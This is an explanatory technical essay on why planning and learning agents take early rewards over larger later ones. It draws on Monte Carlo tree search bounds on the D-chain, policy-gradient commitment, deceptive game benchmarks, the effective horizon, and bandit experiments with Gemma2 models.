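Chess programmers met a similar problem decades earlier. In 1973 Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess master, described the "horizon effect", which arises when a program searches to a fixed depth and ignores everything beyond it. Suppose a program is certain to lose a bishop within its search depth. It may give up a pawn to delay that loss by two moves, past the last move it examines. The program then treats the bishop as saved, although it will lose the bishop as well as the pawn.

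In Wafer Thin Mints, the planner exits early because its calculation omits a future win, whereas the calculation in the chess example omits a future loss. Berliner described this case too, in which a program takes a gain too soon when it could have waited and taken it in a better form.

Chess programs reduce the effect by searching further from unsettled positions, such as those where a capture is possible, until they reach one quiet enough to evaluate. This helps when the missing event is only a few forcing moves away. It would help less in Wafer Thin Mints, where an uneaten mint or an empty corridor is no sign that the search should continue, and the return to the exit may be many ordinary steps away.

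## Does more search time get an agent past an early exit?

More search time helps some planners and does almost nothing for others. The planner in the corridor needed only a longer lookahead, and with 14 steps it found all nine mints and the way out. But in some tasks, every step past the exit looks worse than the one before, and Monte Carlo tree search can need more trials than any computer could run. The standard example is the D-chain, a decision tree so simple that searching every branch soon solves it. Every trial runs to the end and only the final payoff counts, so the failure isn't caused by a short lookahead or a preference for wins.

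### How the search chooses what to try

MCTS spends its time on trials, each of which is one simulated pass through the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe a trial in three steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current state, the search picks one action at each level until it reaches a state it has not visited before or the end of the game.
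2. Evaluation: if the game is over, the search uses the true payoff. Otherwise it estimates one, for example by playing random moves to the end, and adds the new state to the tree.
3. Backpropagation: the search adds the result to the running average of every state on the path and raises each visit count by one.

When time runs out, the agent plays the action with the highest average.

UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, is the usual rule for selection. It picks the action with the highest value of

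X + √(2 ln p / n).

Here X is the average payoff of the trials that took the action, n is the number of those trials, p is the number of trials that reached the state where the choice arises, and ln is the natural logarithm. Many versions replace the 2 with an adjustable constant. The square root is an exploration bonus that shrinks when the search tries the action and slowly grows while the search tries others.

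Suppose an exit scores 0.9 and the search has taken it in 80 of its first 100 trials, while the other 20 trials continued and averaged 0.5. The exit's total is 0.90 + 0.34 = 1.24 and the total for continuing is 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the search exits again. It exits 30 more times before continuing has the higher total.

The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs. A slot machine's average payoff settles because the machine doesn't change, but in a tree, the payoff from continuing depends on the search's later choices. An average of 0.5 may therefore only reflect bad choices deeper in the tree.

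### The D-chain

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, built a tree that exploits this weakness. At each of D steps the agent can exit or continue. Continuing pays nothing in itself. An agent that exits after continuing d times receives 1 − (d+1)/D, and one that continues all D times receives 1. With D = 10, the payoffs are:

| Times continued | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
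|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

This is a greed trap because taking the 0.9 makes the 1 unattainable. It is unusually harsh because each step lowers the reward for exiting, until the final choice between 0 and 1.

The exploration bonus should keep a branch's total above the best payoff in that branch, so that the search doesn't neglect it. On the D-chain, the total for continuing can drop below 1 and stay there for a very long time. Coquelin and Munos therefore describe UCT as too optimistic, meaning that it relies on early averages and explores too little.

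### Counting the trials

In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) repaired and extended the original proof. The easiest case is a "polynomial" variant of UCT, which explores more and uses the rule X + √(√p / n).

Let m(d) be the number of trials that have continued at least d times, so that m(0) is the total. On the trial that first reaches the end, the search has to choose "continue" at every step, so continuing must have at least as high a total as the exit each time. The exit at step d pays 1 − d/D. Beyond it, the search has so far found nothing better than the next exit, which pays 1 − (d+1)/D. The average for continuing is therefore at least 1/D lower, and its bonus has to cover the gap:

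√(√m(d−1) / m(d)) ≥ 1/D, which rearranges to m(d−1) ≥ (m(d)/D²)².

Dividing both sides by D⁴ makes the pattern clearer:

m(d−1)/D⁴ ≥ (m(d)/D⁴)².

Each step back towards the start squares the ratio of m to D⁴, which makes the ratio grow only if m is already above D⁴. Until then, m grows because each step back at least doubles it. Continuing has a lower average than the exit, so the search chooses it only when its bonus is larger, which means that the search has chosen it no more often than the exit.

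With D = 30, D⁴ is 810,000. Counting back from the end of the chain, doubling brings m(8) to more than twice D⁴. Over the remaining eight steps, squaring takes the ratio of m to D⁴ from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and eventually 2^256, a number with 78 digits. In general, the search needs at least 2^(2^k) trials, where k is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D rounded down. This bound is a double exponential because its exponent, 2^k, grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

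Orseau and Munos prove a similar result for the rule in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which uses a neural network to guide its tree search. When the network gives the two actions equal weight, the rule is X + c√p / (n + 1), where c is a constant. The same argument gives m(d−1) ≥ (m(d)/(cD))², and k becomes D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down.

Ordinary UCT does much worse. Its bonus depends on the logarithm of p, so each step back requires an exponential of m(d) instead of its square: m(d−1) ≥ exp(m(d)/(2D²)). Repeating this step produces a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

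| Selection rule | D | Trials needed, at least | Breadth-first search, about 2^D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial UCT | 25 | 2^16, or 65,536 | 34 million |
| Polynomial UCT | 30 | 2^256 | 1.1 billion |
| AlphaZero's rule, c = 2 | 20 | 2^256 | 1 million |
| UCT | 16 | e^32, or 79 trillion | 65,536 |
| UCT | 18 | A number with 2.9 trillion digits | 262,144 |

These figures follow from the formulas. They differ from the examples in the draft by Orseau and Munos, such as 2^1024 for polynomial UCT at D = 25. Those examples appear to use natural logarithms where the formulas use base 2.

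Breadth-first search explores the tree level by level and ignores payoffs, so the exits do not affect where it searches. The minimum of 65,536 trials for polynomial UCT at D = 25 is very loose, which is the only reason breadth-first search seems to need more trials at that depth. Doubling alone raises the minimum to about 17 million, and applying both inequalities step by step, without the rounding in the general formula, raises it to about 2.8 trillion.

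The 2007 paper gives a far larger minimum for polynomial UCT, 10^156,837 trials at D = 20, but that figure depends on an algebra error. The corrected argument gives a minimum of only about half a million trials at that depth, which comes entirely from the doubling step.

### Does the search get there eventually?

UCT reaches the end if it runs for long enough, because the logarithm in its bonus keeps growing and brings the search back to every action again and again. *Agent-UCT* (2026), which includes a proof in the computer checker Lean, gives an upper bound on how long a variant of the rule takes to try every action a given number of times. With two actions, the usual constant and no penalties, the bound for trying each action more than ten times is about 1.6 billion choices. In practice the wait is usually much shorter, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of visits required.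 On a chain the waits also compound, because the search faces the second choice only when it continues at the first.

According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the original analysis of UCT's speed assumed a kind of independence that doesn't hold in a tree, and later researchers proved convergence for polynomial bonuses instead. But a polynomial bonus doesn't solve the D-chain problem either, as the calculation above shows.

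### How far the result applies

The bounds measure how long the search takes to find the best payoff, not how much the agent loses by missing it. An agent that takes the first exit gives up only 1/D of the best payoff, which is a tenth at D = 10 and a thirtieth at D = 30. As the chain gets longer, the search takes longer to find the best payoff, but the agent loses a smaller share by missing it. By contrast, an agent that leaves Wafer Thin Mints without eating anything gives up all nine points.

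The two tasks also give a search opposite evidence about whether to stay. Each mint raises the score the agent can leave with, so a search that looks far enough ahead finds steady evidence for staying. On the D-chain, all the evidence before the last step favours leaving. The D-chain is closer to Invest, where the player must give up points before gaining more, and it doesn't explain why so many planners took the exit in the 2018 experiment.

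The size of the rewards also matters, because the bonus suits rewards between 0 and 1. If the exits of a ten-step chain gave 9, 8, 7 and so on in whole points, polynomial UCT would need at least 2^256 trials, by a formula that Orseau and Munos give for this case. With fractional rewards, the proven minimum is only 512. Most games count whole points, so a designer who forgets to rescale them could make such a trap far worse.

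The bounds don't apply to a search that keeps track of which branches it has finished. There are only 11 ways to play through a ten-step chain, so a search that never repeats one will reach the end by its eleventh complete trial. *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) introduces one such method, AmEx-MCTS, which chooses the highest-rated action that doesn't lead into a fully explored part of the tree. *Neural-Guided Equation Discovery* (2025) explains that, to avoid distorting the averages, AmEx-MCTS passes the new result up the tree only if it beats the current estimate for the action the search would otherwise have chosen.

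AmEx-MCTS helps when exits end the game. In a large tree, fully explored parts are rare, so it behaves like ordinary MCTS. Orseau and Munos therefore suggest replacing each exit with an endless subtree where the search can keep looking for something better. Breadth-first search then needs 2^D steps, and the bounds for the other rules apply.

The AlphaZero result also assumes that the neural network gives both actions equal weight and supplies no estimate of their value. A trained network that favoured continuing would raise that branch's bonus and could greatly shorten the search, while one that favoured the exit would lengthen it.

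### Other searches on the D-chain

Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer version of UCT that explores more near the start of the tree, where averages take longest to become reliable. Its worst case grows exponentially with the tree's depth D, much more slowly than UCT's double exponential. However, it wastes effort on easy trees. If one branch contained only zeros and the other only ones, the search would still divide its trials almost evenly between them for a time exponential in D.

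Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, tested a different approach. Boltzmann exploration picks actions at random, with a probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), so an action that looks bad still has some chance. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. The researchers compared UCT with three such methods:

- MENTS, an earlier method, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. This draws the search towards parts of the tree where it still has many options.
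- BTS has no entropy bonus. It values each state by its best action instead of by an average, so in a game without chance a single trial that reaches the end can pass its payoff of 1 all the way back to the start.
- DENTS works like BTS but adds an entropy bonus that fades as the search goes on.

They also ran a chain in which the end paid only 0.5, so that taking the first exit was correct.

| Search | 10 steps, end pays 1 | 10 steps, end pays 0.5 | 20 steps, end pays 1 |
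|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | Stays at 0.9 | Correct | Not reported |
| MENTS | Finds the end at higher temperatures | Wrong at higher temperatures | Finds the end at higher temperatures |
| BTS | Finds the end with enough randomness | Correct | Does not find the end |
| DENTS | Finds the end with enough randomness | Correct | Finds the end after careful tuning |

UCT stayed at 0.9 regardless of its exploration constant. The proven bounds are very weak at this depth, so the experiment is better evidence that short chains are also a problem.

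The permanent exploration bonus in MENTS can make it continue when exiting would score higher. At a temperature of 1, it values continuing at 2.74 and the exit at 0.9 even when the reward at the end is only 0.5, because the value of continuing includes the entropy collected along the way. More search only reinforces this error. A temperature of 0.1 corrected it, but MENTS then had difficulty finding the end of the original chain without extra random moves.

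BTS still failed on the 20-step task, although its error is guaranteed to shrink exponentially with the number of trials, at a rate that depends on the task. A search that chooses at random between continuing and exiting will continue ten times in a row in about one in 1,000 trials, and 20 times in a row in about one in a million.

The extra randomness did not weaken play in Go. With five seconds per move, versions of BTS and DENTS beat a search using AlphaGo Zero's rule by 57 games to 43 and 58 to 42. They ran four to five times as many trials per move, so speed may explain part of the advantage.

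*Boltzmann-based Exploration for Robust Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to teams. On a ten-step chain with two agents, where both earn nothing extra for choosing the same path, its method removed the loss in far fewer iterations than a standard team planner based on UCT. On a grid with holes and two goals, it reached both goals up to 40 percent more often. But on an oil-rig inspection task with rewards spread densely across the map, the best version had no entropy bonus.

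A search can also limit how much time it spends on any one reward. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes an algorithm called √LTS, which in effect starts a new search at every state it visits and divides its time among these searches according to weights. If the weights are the rewards found so far, √LTS reaches the end of the D-chain within (D+1)2^D visits. For 20 steps, this limit is about 22 million visits, only 21 times the figure for breadth-first search.

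The rewards can even help, since the limit falls to about 43,000 visits if the best payoff lies beneath a reward halfway down the 20-step chain. Orseau and colleagues proved these limits mathematically rather than measuring them in a game. They caution that the examples don't show √LTS is better than MCTS in general, particularly in games with chance or an opponent.

They also show that a single tempting exit can greatly slow a search. Suppose one reward of 0.5 is beside the start and a reward of 1 is 20 levels down the other branch. A search with AlphaZero's rule and equal weights needs at least 69 billion trials, while breadth-first search needs about two million at most.

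### When more search makes the choice worse

Exploring more widely can also lead to worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss, and found that UCT often chose worse moves when it searched longer. In the harshest of these games, only one move from each winning position preserves the win. They proved that a large enough exploration constant makes UCT deteriorate in these harshest games even if it can evaluate each position perfectly.

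The cause is again averaging. A very large constant makes the search spread its trials evenly, like breadth-first search. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the two averages converge and no longer show which move is better. The proof uses an unrealistic constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, compared with a usual value near 1.4, but the effect appeared in the experiments under a wide range of conditions.

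## Why do learning agents settle for the early reward?

A learning agent settles for an early reward when the longer route yields a low score at the agent's current level of skill. It has no forward model, so it estimates the value of an action from what followed that action in its own past play, which is close to random early in training. Random play almost never completes a route that needs many correct moves in a row, even if a skilled agent would score very well on it. The agent therefore learns to take the early reward, and then collects less and less evidence about the longer route.

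### The value of staying under random play

Suppose an agent can exit at once for 1 point or stay. If it stays, it faces n two-way choices in a row, and it gets 10 points if every choice is correct and nothing otherwise. An agent that knows the correct choices should stay, but one that chooses at random gets all n right with probability 1/2^n, so staying is worth only 10/2^n points to it on average.

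| Number of choices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying under random play | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Value of exiting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Staying looks better than exiting with up to three choices and worse with four or more. These estimates are correct for the agent's current play, because a random agent that faces four choices earns more by exiting. They don't measure how much the agent could earn if it played as well as possible.

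If the agent gets each of n choices right with probability q, staying is worth 10q^n on average. That beats the exit once q passes 56 percent with four choices, 79 percent with ten and 89 percent with twenty. The agent has to reach that accuracy on the later choices before it stops practising them.

A short lookahead is not the cause here. Every episode runs to its end, and the agent counts every reward it receives.

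### How learning makes the exit more common

Many learning agents use a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly in whatever direction seems to raise the expected return. In the simplest version the agent keeps a number θ for each action and picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), a rule called softmax. *Small steps no more* (2025) writes out the update. After the agent takes action a and receives reward R, with π for an action's current probability and η for the learning rate:

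- θ for the action taken rises by η(1 − π)R
- θ for every other action falls by ηπR

For example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 might start out equally likely to exit or stay. One exit earns 1 point and raises the probability of exiting to 52.5 percent. A failed stay earns no points, so the probabilities don't change. A successful stay earns 10 points and raises both the probability of staying and the probability of the correct move at each later choice to 73 percent.

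With four choices, one early success is enough to make staying worth more than taking the early reward. Staying is then worth 10 × 0.73^4, or about 2.9 points. With ten choices, it would still be worth only 0.4 points after the same success.

Until the agent first succeeds, it learns only from its exits, and each exit makes another more likely. The table shows an agent that faces ten choices and has not yet succeeded, alongside one that keeps choosing at random.

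| Episodes so far | Probability that the learner exits next time | Times the learner has stayed | Times a random agent has stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | about 18 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | about 31 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | about 43 | 5,000 |

The last 9,000 episodes add only about a dozen stays. At this level of skill, a stay succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so the learner has about a 4 percent chance of finding the 10 points in 10,000 episodes. The random agent has a 99 percent chance of finding them, although it would not learn from it.

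Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, describe this as a vicious cycle in which a bad update gives a worse policy, which then collects worse data. They demonstrate it with two slot-machine arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. They use natural policy gradient, a faster method that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so a rare action gets a larger update.

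They also subtracted a baseline, or reference level, from each reward, which leaves the average update unchanged. With a baseline of −1, the rewards became 2 and 1, so even the worthless arm became more likely each time the agent pulled it. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the agent ended on the worthless arm 5 percent of the time at the lowest rate, 14 percent at the middle rate and 22 percent at the highest.

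A higher baseline has the opposite effect. In a task with three arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that gave updates of equal variance. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 arm, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best arm. They prove that a baseline between the best and second-best rewards always leads the agent to the best arm in this task, because every update then raises the probability of choosing it.

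That solution doesn't carry over directly to the exit example. A baseline of 2 would discourage exiting by making each exit count as −1, but it would also make each failed stay count as −2, and nearly all stays fail at first.

### Can an agent get stuck for good?

Whether the commitment is permanent depends on the method. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure called the committal rate, which describes how fast the probability of all the other actions shrinks if an agent happens to choose the same action every time. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α, where t is the number of updates, the rate is α.

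An agent can get stuck on a bad action for ever if the probability of its other actions shrinks at a rate above 1, where a rate of 1 means shrinking like 1/t. The chance of never trying anything else is the product of the bad action's probabilities at every step. With plain softmax policy gradient, the rate is exactly 1 and this product falls to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. With natural policy gradient, the other actions' probability shrinks exponentially, which is an infinite rate. The product then stays above zero, and the agent may never switch.

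From this, Mei and colleagues derive a trade-off for methods that have no outside information about which action is best. A method that is certain to reach the best action converges no faster than 1/t, while any faster method has some chance of settling on the wrong one. Their analysis assumes rewards without noise. They suggest that the trade-off explains why popular algorithms built on natural policy gradient can give very different results with different random seeds.

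A suitable baseline can keep a learning agent from settling for the early reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient is guaranteed to reach the best policy if the baseline is the policy's own expected reward. It also examines how baselines affect commitment as well as variance.

*Small steps no more* gives the strongest guarantee for the plain method. In a task with a single decision, softmax policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute θ from features shared between actions, under further conditions.

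The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent in the exit example learns to stay. If there were four or more later choices and they remained random, exiting would be the best action, and the theorem would guarantee that the agent ends up exiting. Staying becomes better only once the agent has improved at the later choices, which a theorem about single decisions doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes. The learner in the table will always keep trying to stay occasionally, but the gaps between tries soon grow to thousands of episodes.

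Chance matters most when two actions look almost equally good. Lattimore's *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a task with many bad actions and two good ones that differ by a small gap Δ. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it unevenly. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of the two, effectively chosen at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad actions have gone. Avoiding this requires a learning rate on the order of Δ². For a gap of 0.01 that is about 0.0001, which makes learning very slow.

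This proof uses a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. A follow-up, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), shows that a similarly small learning rate is enough in the ordinary step-by-step version, but does not show that the rate must be that small.

In Lattimore's task, an agent that settles on the wrong action loses little reward, because the two actions are nearly equal. In a greed trap it could lose much more. In the exit example with three choices, exiting is worth 1 and staying is worth 1.25 under random play. These values are close enough that chance could easily lead an agent to settle on exiting, but a skilled agent would earn ten times as much by staying.

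### Long tasks are slow even without bad luck

In a task with many steps, policy gradient can be extremely slow even if the agent knows the exact average effect of every update. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain-like task with at most three actions in each state. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all actions and practises from every state equally often, so it doesn't lack data about any part of the chain.

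Each state's best action depends on the agent having already learned what to do in states nearer the end. Until it has, the wrong action looks better and becomes more probable, and the agent later has to undo that. Li and colleagues prove that the time needed to learn a state in the main chain is at least roughly the time needed for the state two places before it in the learning order, raised to the power 1.5.

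Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the later ones take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The total grows double-exponentially with the effective length of the task, as it did for tree search on the D-chain.

Natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown when it has exact information, because its speed doesn't depend on the number of states. But when it has to learn from samples, it can commit permanently to the wrong habit. A designer therefore has to weigh that risk against the chance that the safe method will take too long to learn the right one.

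The closest of these experiments to a greed trap is Chung and colleagues' test of baselines in a four-room maze on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring rooms hold goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room holds a goal worth 1, which is still the best after discounting. Agents with low baselines quickly became predictable and often settled for less than the best. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. Agents with high baselines earned more but had not fully settled on the best route by the end. The researchers calculated each action's value exactly, so a learner that had to estimate those values would have a harder task.

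### What a trained agent did in the deceptive games

Bontrager and colleagues trained a learning agent on four of the deceptive games using A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that also learns to predict future reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. The agent's only input was the pixels on the screen. The researchers kept the standard settings for Atari games instead of tuning them for each game.

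For each level, they trained five agents from different random seeds, for 5 million frames each. Early tests had run for 20 million, but the agents usually stopped changing within 2 million. Every algorithm then played each game about 150 times, and so did six planning agents.

| Level | A2C, average score | Best of the six planners |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 3.79 | 4.0 |
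| DeceptiCoins 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 190.1 |
| Flower | 228.9 | 605.0 |
| Wafer Thin Mints | −6.2 | 8.75 |

The study's three DeceptiCoins levels offer the same choice between two paths but differ in size. The agent learned to take the richer path on the smallest level and, after several times as much training, on the middle one. On the largest, it settled on the poorer path. We would expect this from the random-play example, because the agent starts beside the poorer path, and a longer route to the better coins makes the agent less likely to find them by accident. But the study varied only the size of the level, and a larger level also makes everything else about the game harder to learn, so the longer route may not be the only cause.

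In Flower, the player collects flowers that start as seeds worth nothing and grow until they are worth ten points. When the player picks one and steps away, another begins to grow in its place. The best plan is to wait until each flower is mature. A2C's score rose at first, as it learned where the flowers were, and then dropped. Recordings show that it had found a circuit through all the flowers and was getting faster, so each flower had less time to grow.

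The drop needs explaining because a small enough step along the exact policy gradient cannot lower the return that the method is maximising. Noisy or approximate updates could cause it. The score on the graph could also differ from the return the agent was learning to maximise, which in A2C normally gives later rewards less weight. Bontrager and colleagues don't test these explanations. They suggest that the agent bases its expectations on its latest speed and loses track of how much it earned when it was slower.

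They also warn that some of the higher-scoring planners may have done well only because they were bad at reaching flowers, like the A2C agent before training.

The three bankers in Invest offer different terms, with the delays measured in game steps:

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay | Profit per 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 3.3 |

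Before training, A2C bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them, because the immediate effect of meeting one is a loss of points, and its score fell. It dropped Blue first, then Red, then Green. That order matches the length of the delays, not the number of points each banker takes, since Red takes the most. Later it went back to Green alone, although Red earns twice as much in the same time.

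All five agents also picked up an odd habit. After investing, each agent ran to a far corner of the level, waited there until the banker returned, and ran back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom. Standing beside the banker would have been quicker. The run took about as long as the delay, so the reward tended to arrive when the agent reached the corner. The agents seem to have learned that investing and then touching the corner brings points. Bontrager and colleagues compare this with B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed rituals when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

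A2C still beat five of the six planners at Invest. It could learn over many episodes that Green eventually raises the score, whereas a planner's short lookahead covers only the initial loss.

In Wafer Thin Mints, the agent was still improving when training stopped, so its score is a poor guide to how well it would have done with more training. A waiter in this level drops mints at random, so even a good strategy sometimes ends badly. The agent rushed to the first mints and then mostly stayed in that room. It never learned to save its last mints for the end, when eating them is safest.

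All of these games set an early reward against a later one. The study had no pair of levels with and without an exit, so it did not isolate the effect of an early win. Adding one level to the study could show whether a trained agent would exit Wafer Thin Mints as readily as the planners did.

### How often random play gives the right answer

Greed traps are designed to mislead, but in ordinary tasks random play is a surprisingly good guide to which actions are best. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan collected 155 tasks without randomness from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen collection and 33 on small grid mazes. They listed every state of each task, up to tens of millions, to calculate exactly what each action is worth if the agent plays at random afterwards.

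In 104 of the tasks, an agent plays perfectly if it always takes the action that would earn the highest average total reward if every later action were random. The researchers then trained PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, for 5 million steps on each task.

| Is it optimal to follow the random-play values? | Tasks | PPO found an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 104 | 80 (77%) |
| No | 51 | 15 (29%) |

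To turn this into a measure of difficulty, Laidlaw and colleagues use a simple algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step of the task, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each one with m rounds of random play to the end, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A actions and an episode of T steps, this takes T²A^k m steps of play in total. The same quantity can be written as T²A^H, where

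H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Roughly, it is how far ahead an agent must plan exhaustively before it can rely on random play for the rest. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, it is at most 10.2.

In the exit example with ten choices, GORP has to try sequences of at least eight actions. The best eight-action sequence stays, gets seven choices right and leaves three to chance, for an average reward of 1.25. With one action fewer, the average falls to 0.625, which is less than the reward for exiting. The effective horizon is about ten, nearly the full length of the task.

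Delaying a reward does not by itself lengthen the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a task in which every correct action earns a point, and a second version that gives all the points at the end. The effective horizon is the same in both versions, because random play to the end of the episode collects the points either way. By this measure, a late reward is hard to find only when random play rarely earns it.

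The measure predicts performance fairly well. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the predicted training time has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual time, where 1 would mean the same order for both. For DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, the correlation is 0.74. The training times of PPO and DQN correlate with each other at 0.77.

The measure does less well with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the grid mazes and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Another measure, which excludes all rewards beyond a fixed window, did worse for PPO at 0.20 but much better for DQN at 0.70. The researchers call their own measure accurate here, which overstates these results.

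In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to tasks that involve chance. They gave the same 155 tasks "sticky" controls, which repeat the previous action 25 percent of the time. In more than half of the tasks, an agent that followed the random-play values still earned at least 95 percent of the best possible return.

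GORP fails in such tasks because it memorises a fixed list of moves, so the researchers replaced it with SQIRL, which explores at random and uses a neural network to estimate the values. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85 percent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. The researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each task, so they present it as a way to understand the other algorithms rather than replace them.

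These results support the account of why learning agents go wrong, but they cover much more than greed traps. Random play can also undervalue a good route because the route is dangerous. If the shortest way to a goal is a narrow bridge, a random agent will usually fall off, so a long detour will look better even though it offers no early reward.

A task can also be very hard without misleading the agent. Without the exit in the ten-choice example, every correct move has a higher random-play value than the wrong one, so always picking the higher-valued move is optimal. But a random agent would still find the reward only about once in 1,000 attempts. The effective horizon is about ten with or without the exit, so it measures how hard the reward is to find but not whether an early reward misleads the agent.

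### Greediness in language models

Language model agents can show a similar habit. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models a row of coloured buttons, each with its own average reward, and told them to maximise their total reward over 50 presses. The prompt listed the earlier presses and their rewards. The models had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and in most tests they could reason in writing before each choice.

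The models did most of their exploring in the first ten presses, then kept returning to the best button they had found so far. With ten buttons, the smallest model had tried 40 percent of them on average by the end, and the two larger models had tried 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 percent. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried 45 percent.

The smallest model also tended to repeat earlier choices. When the researchers filled its history with repeats of one button, it chose that button up to 96 percent of the time, even if the button gave low rewards. The largest model did so only 14 percent of the time and was mostly greedy instead.

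Ignorance of a better method does not fully explain the results. The researchers asked the largest model to write out UCB, a standard rule with an exploration bonus like the one in UCT, then calculate its values and follow them. The model's calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But even after a correct calculation, the model pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58 percent of cases (64 percent in the paper's introduction) and the one UCB recommended in only 21 percent.

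Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning. The models played many different sets of buttons, and the training reinforced the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. Afterward, both models lost less reward by pressing worse buttons. The smallest model's coverage of the ten buttons had fallen after 10,000 updates, but it ended 12 percent higher than before training. Giving a bonus point during training for each untried button the model pressed raised coverage more, from about 50 to 70 percent.

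In this experiment, the model was already greedy before reinforcement learning, which made it less so. This is compatible with the rest of the evidence because the task differs from a greed trap. Pressing one button never closes off another, and if the model finds a good button early, it can keep collecting rewards from it for the rest of the 50 presses. Exploration therefore leads to a reward within the same episode, often after one lucky press, and ordinary training can reinforce it. In the ten-choice example, the agent would have to make ten correct moves in a row before it received any reward for exploring.

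The dip in coverage after 10,000 updates is consistent with an agent that first learns to exploit what it already knows, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one small model. All of the models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

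## When does the reward itself favour the early win?

The reward favours the early win when waiting lowers the value of the win by more than the extra points add. A discount factor, a penalty for each step or a risk of dying can all have this effect. Taking the early win is then optimal under the objective as written, so deeper search or longer training only makes the agent take it more reliably.

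### How discounting charges for delay

Suppose leaving now is worth W, while an agent that stays can leave T steps later with C extra points, which it receives at the end. A discount factor γ multiplies the weight of a reward by γ for each step of delay, so waiting is worth γ^T (W + C). That beats W only if

C > W(γ^(−T) − 1).

If a win is worth 10 points and waiting delays it by 50 steps, the agent needs more than 6.5 extra points for waiting to give a higher return at γ = 0.99, and more than 0.5 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, any extra points would be enough.

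A larger win bonus makes leaving early more attractive. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 50 steps removes 39.5 percent of the win's value, which is about 4 points if the win is worth 10 and 395 points if it is worth 1,000. Raising the bonus to make sure the agent finishes the game may therefore cause it to give up more points.

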